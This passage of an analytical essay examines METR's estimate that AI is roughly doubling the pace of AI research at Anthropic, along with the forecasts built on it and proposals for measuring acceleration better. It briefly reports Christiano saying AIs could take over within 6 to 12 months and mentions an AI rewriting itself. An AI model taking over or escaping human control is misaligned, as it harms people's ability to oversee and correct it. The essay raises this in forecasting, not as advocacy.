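The estimate that an eightfold rise in code output means a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' total output changes little with how well code can replace other kinds of work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will have moved their time away from coding. They might now spend only 17 per cent of it on code, and AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for code output to have risen eightfold. If code can replace other kinds of work, researchers will have moved time towards coding, and a roughly fivefold speed-up is enough. Kwa finds that total output rises between 2.75-fold and 2.9-fold in both cases.

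The figure of 8 is less certain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code for comparable tasks when they could use AI. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as Kwa's example of a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. If half the new code is padding, researchers' output only doubles, and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. But AI probably helps with more than code. Kwa's best guess is that it multiplies researchers' output by about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

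Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is not a reliable way to measure the effect. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) also criticised a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing its small sample, its framing, and a summary that counted a missing answer as a "no".

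Controlled trials would be better, but they have become hard to run. In a later study described by METR (2026), one developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours, for fear of having to spend twenty hours on them without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

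### Superintelligence within a year?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) runs a similar calculation in the opposite direction. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

If overall progress has doubled entirely because of better software, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3, because training compute is growing no faster than before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed-up of labour must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour, which brings her estimate of the labour speed-up to about 10. She means that every researcher does ten days of work in one, which is better than having ten times as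 many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

If AI keeps improving, it should speed up AI researchers further, and they should then improve it faster. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds this way, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation assumes that the doubling is real, that AI caused nearly all of it, that nothing will stop the gains from compounding, and that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the less tidy parts of research. The estimate of 10 is very sensitive to the first assumption. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and software accounts for half of it, software progress is 1.8 times as fast, and labour has risen about 3.2-fold. The evidence on bottlenecks is thin. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously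 prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

Even without assuming compounding, Lifland and colleagues forecast early dates for when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. If progress continues in a straight line at its recent pace, they expect this by the end of 2027. When they extrapolate from the speed-up that staff report, they get mid-2028. But even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, which is a reason to take their new dates less literally.

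### What each side can take from this

METR's estimate supports the view that takeoff will be fast, and it surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cunningham and colleagues in July, and Naam in September, calculated that the self-improvement loop was too weak to sustain itself, but they did so before METR published its assessment.

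Christiano, the best-known defender of a continuous takeoff, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him as saying that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with continuity, because a company that spends a year at 1.9 times its old pace ends up 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, and AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. His economic forecast is harder to reconcile with such rapid progress. He expected world output to double over four years before the transformation, but output is still growing at roughly 3 per cent a year, so a transformation within the next year or two would leave no time for that doubling.

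Yudkowsky was right that AI would start to improve the process that produces AI, but people are still part of that process. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". A company whose engineers have very good AI assistants is still some way from Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that rewrites itself in an hour.

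It is less clear whether one project will pull ahead. If only Anthropic had accelerated, it would gain on its rivals each year by the equivalent of 0.9 years of progress at the old pace, but its best released model was level with OpenAI's in October. Either OpenAI has accelerated too, Anthropic started from behind, or Anthropic's lead is in models it hasn't released. METR has not published a comparable study of any other laboratory, which may be part of why the acceleration looks strongest at Anthropic.

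### A lasting acceleration or a single gain

A doubling in the pace of AI development could be the start of an explosion or a one-time improvement. Faster coding might be a one-time gain, because once AI writes all the code a laboratory can use, writing it faster adds nothing. A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself would also raise the pace to a new level, where it would stay.

Suppose Anthropic's pace is now exactly twice the old one. The table gives the progress it would make from here, in years of progress at the old rate, if the pace stays the same, doubles every year, or doubles with every two years' worth of progress. (In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth and roughly doubled its pace.)

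| What the pace does | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 1.2 | 3.4 | Vertical after about 17 months |

After six months, the three paths are almost impossible to tell apart. Their paces would by then be 2, 2.8 and 3.1, but an estimate as uncertain as METR's current one, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, could hardly distinguish them. By the time the difference is obvious, the fastest path is only a few months from becoming vertical.

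More precise measurements would therefore be very useful. METR could repeat its estimate every few months, counting unreleased models from the date they finish training. The tests would have to be hard enough that models could still improve on them, which is becoming difficult to achieve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Using several measures helps, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with measures including its general index, the length of tasks that models can complete and a combined mathematics score.

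Laboratories could also publish how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount fell faster and faster while staff numbers and the computing for experiments grew at their usual rates, the acceleration would be continuing. A rapid fall for a year, followed by a return to the old rate, would mean the gain was temporary. Anthropic evidently has such estimates, since its redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress.

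The parts of research that AI does badly deserve the most attention, because they will limit the overall pace once everything else is fast. OpenAI could keep a fixed set of inference coding tasks and report each new model's success rate on it. Research judgement matters at least as much as coding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. If that figure stalled while the amount of code kept rising, a one-off gain would look more likely.

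Finally, researchers can look for acceleration outside the laboratories' own tests. METR has started to examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Companies can't redact these records, and tuning a model to them is harder than tuning it to a benchmark. But the records lag behind what the laboratories can do in private, so they are better for confirming an acceleration than for detecting one early.
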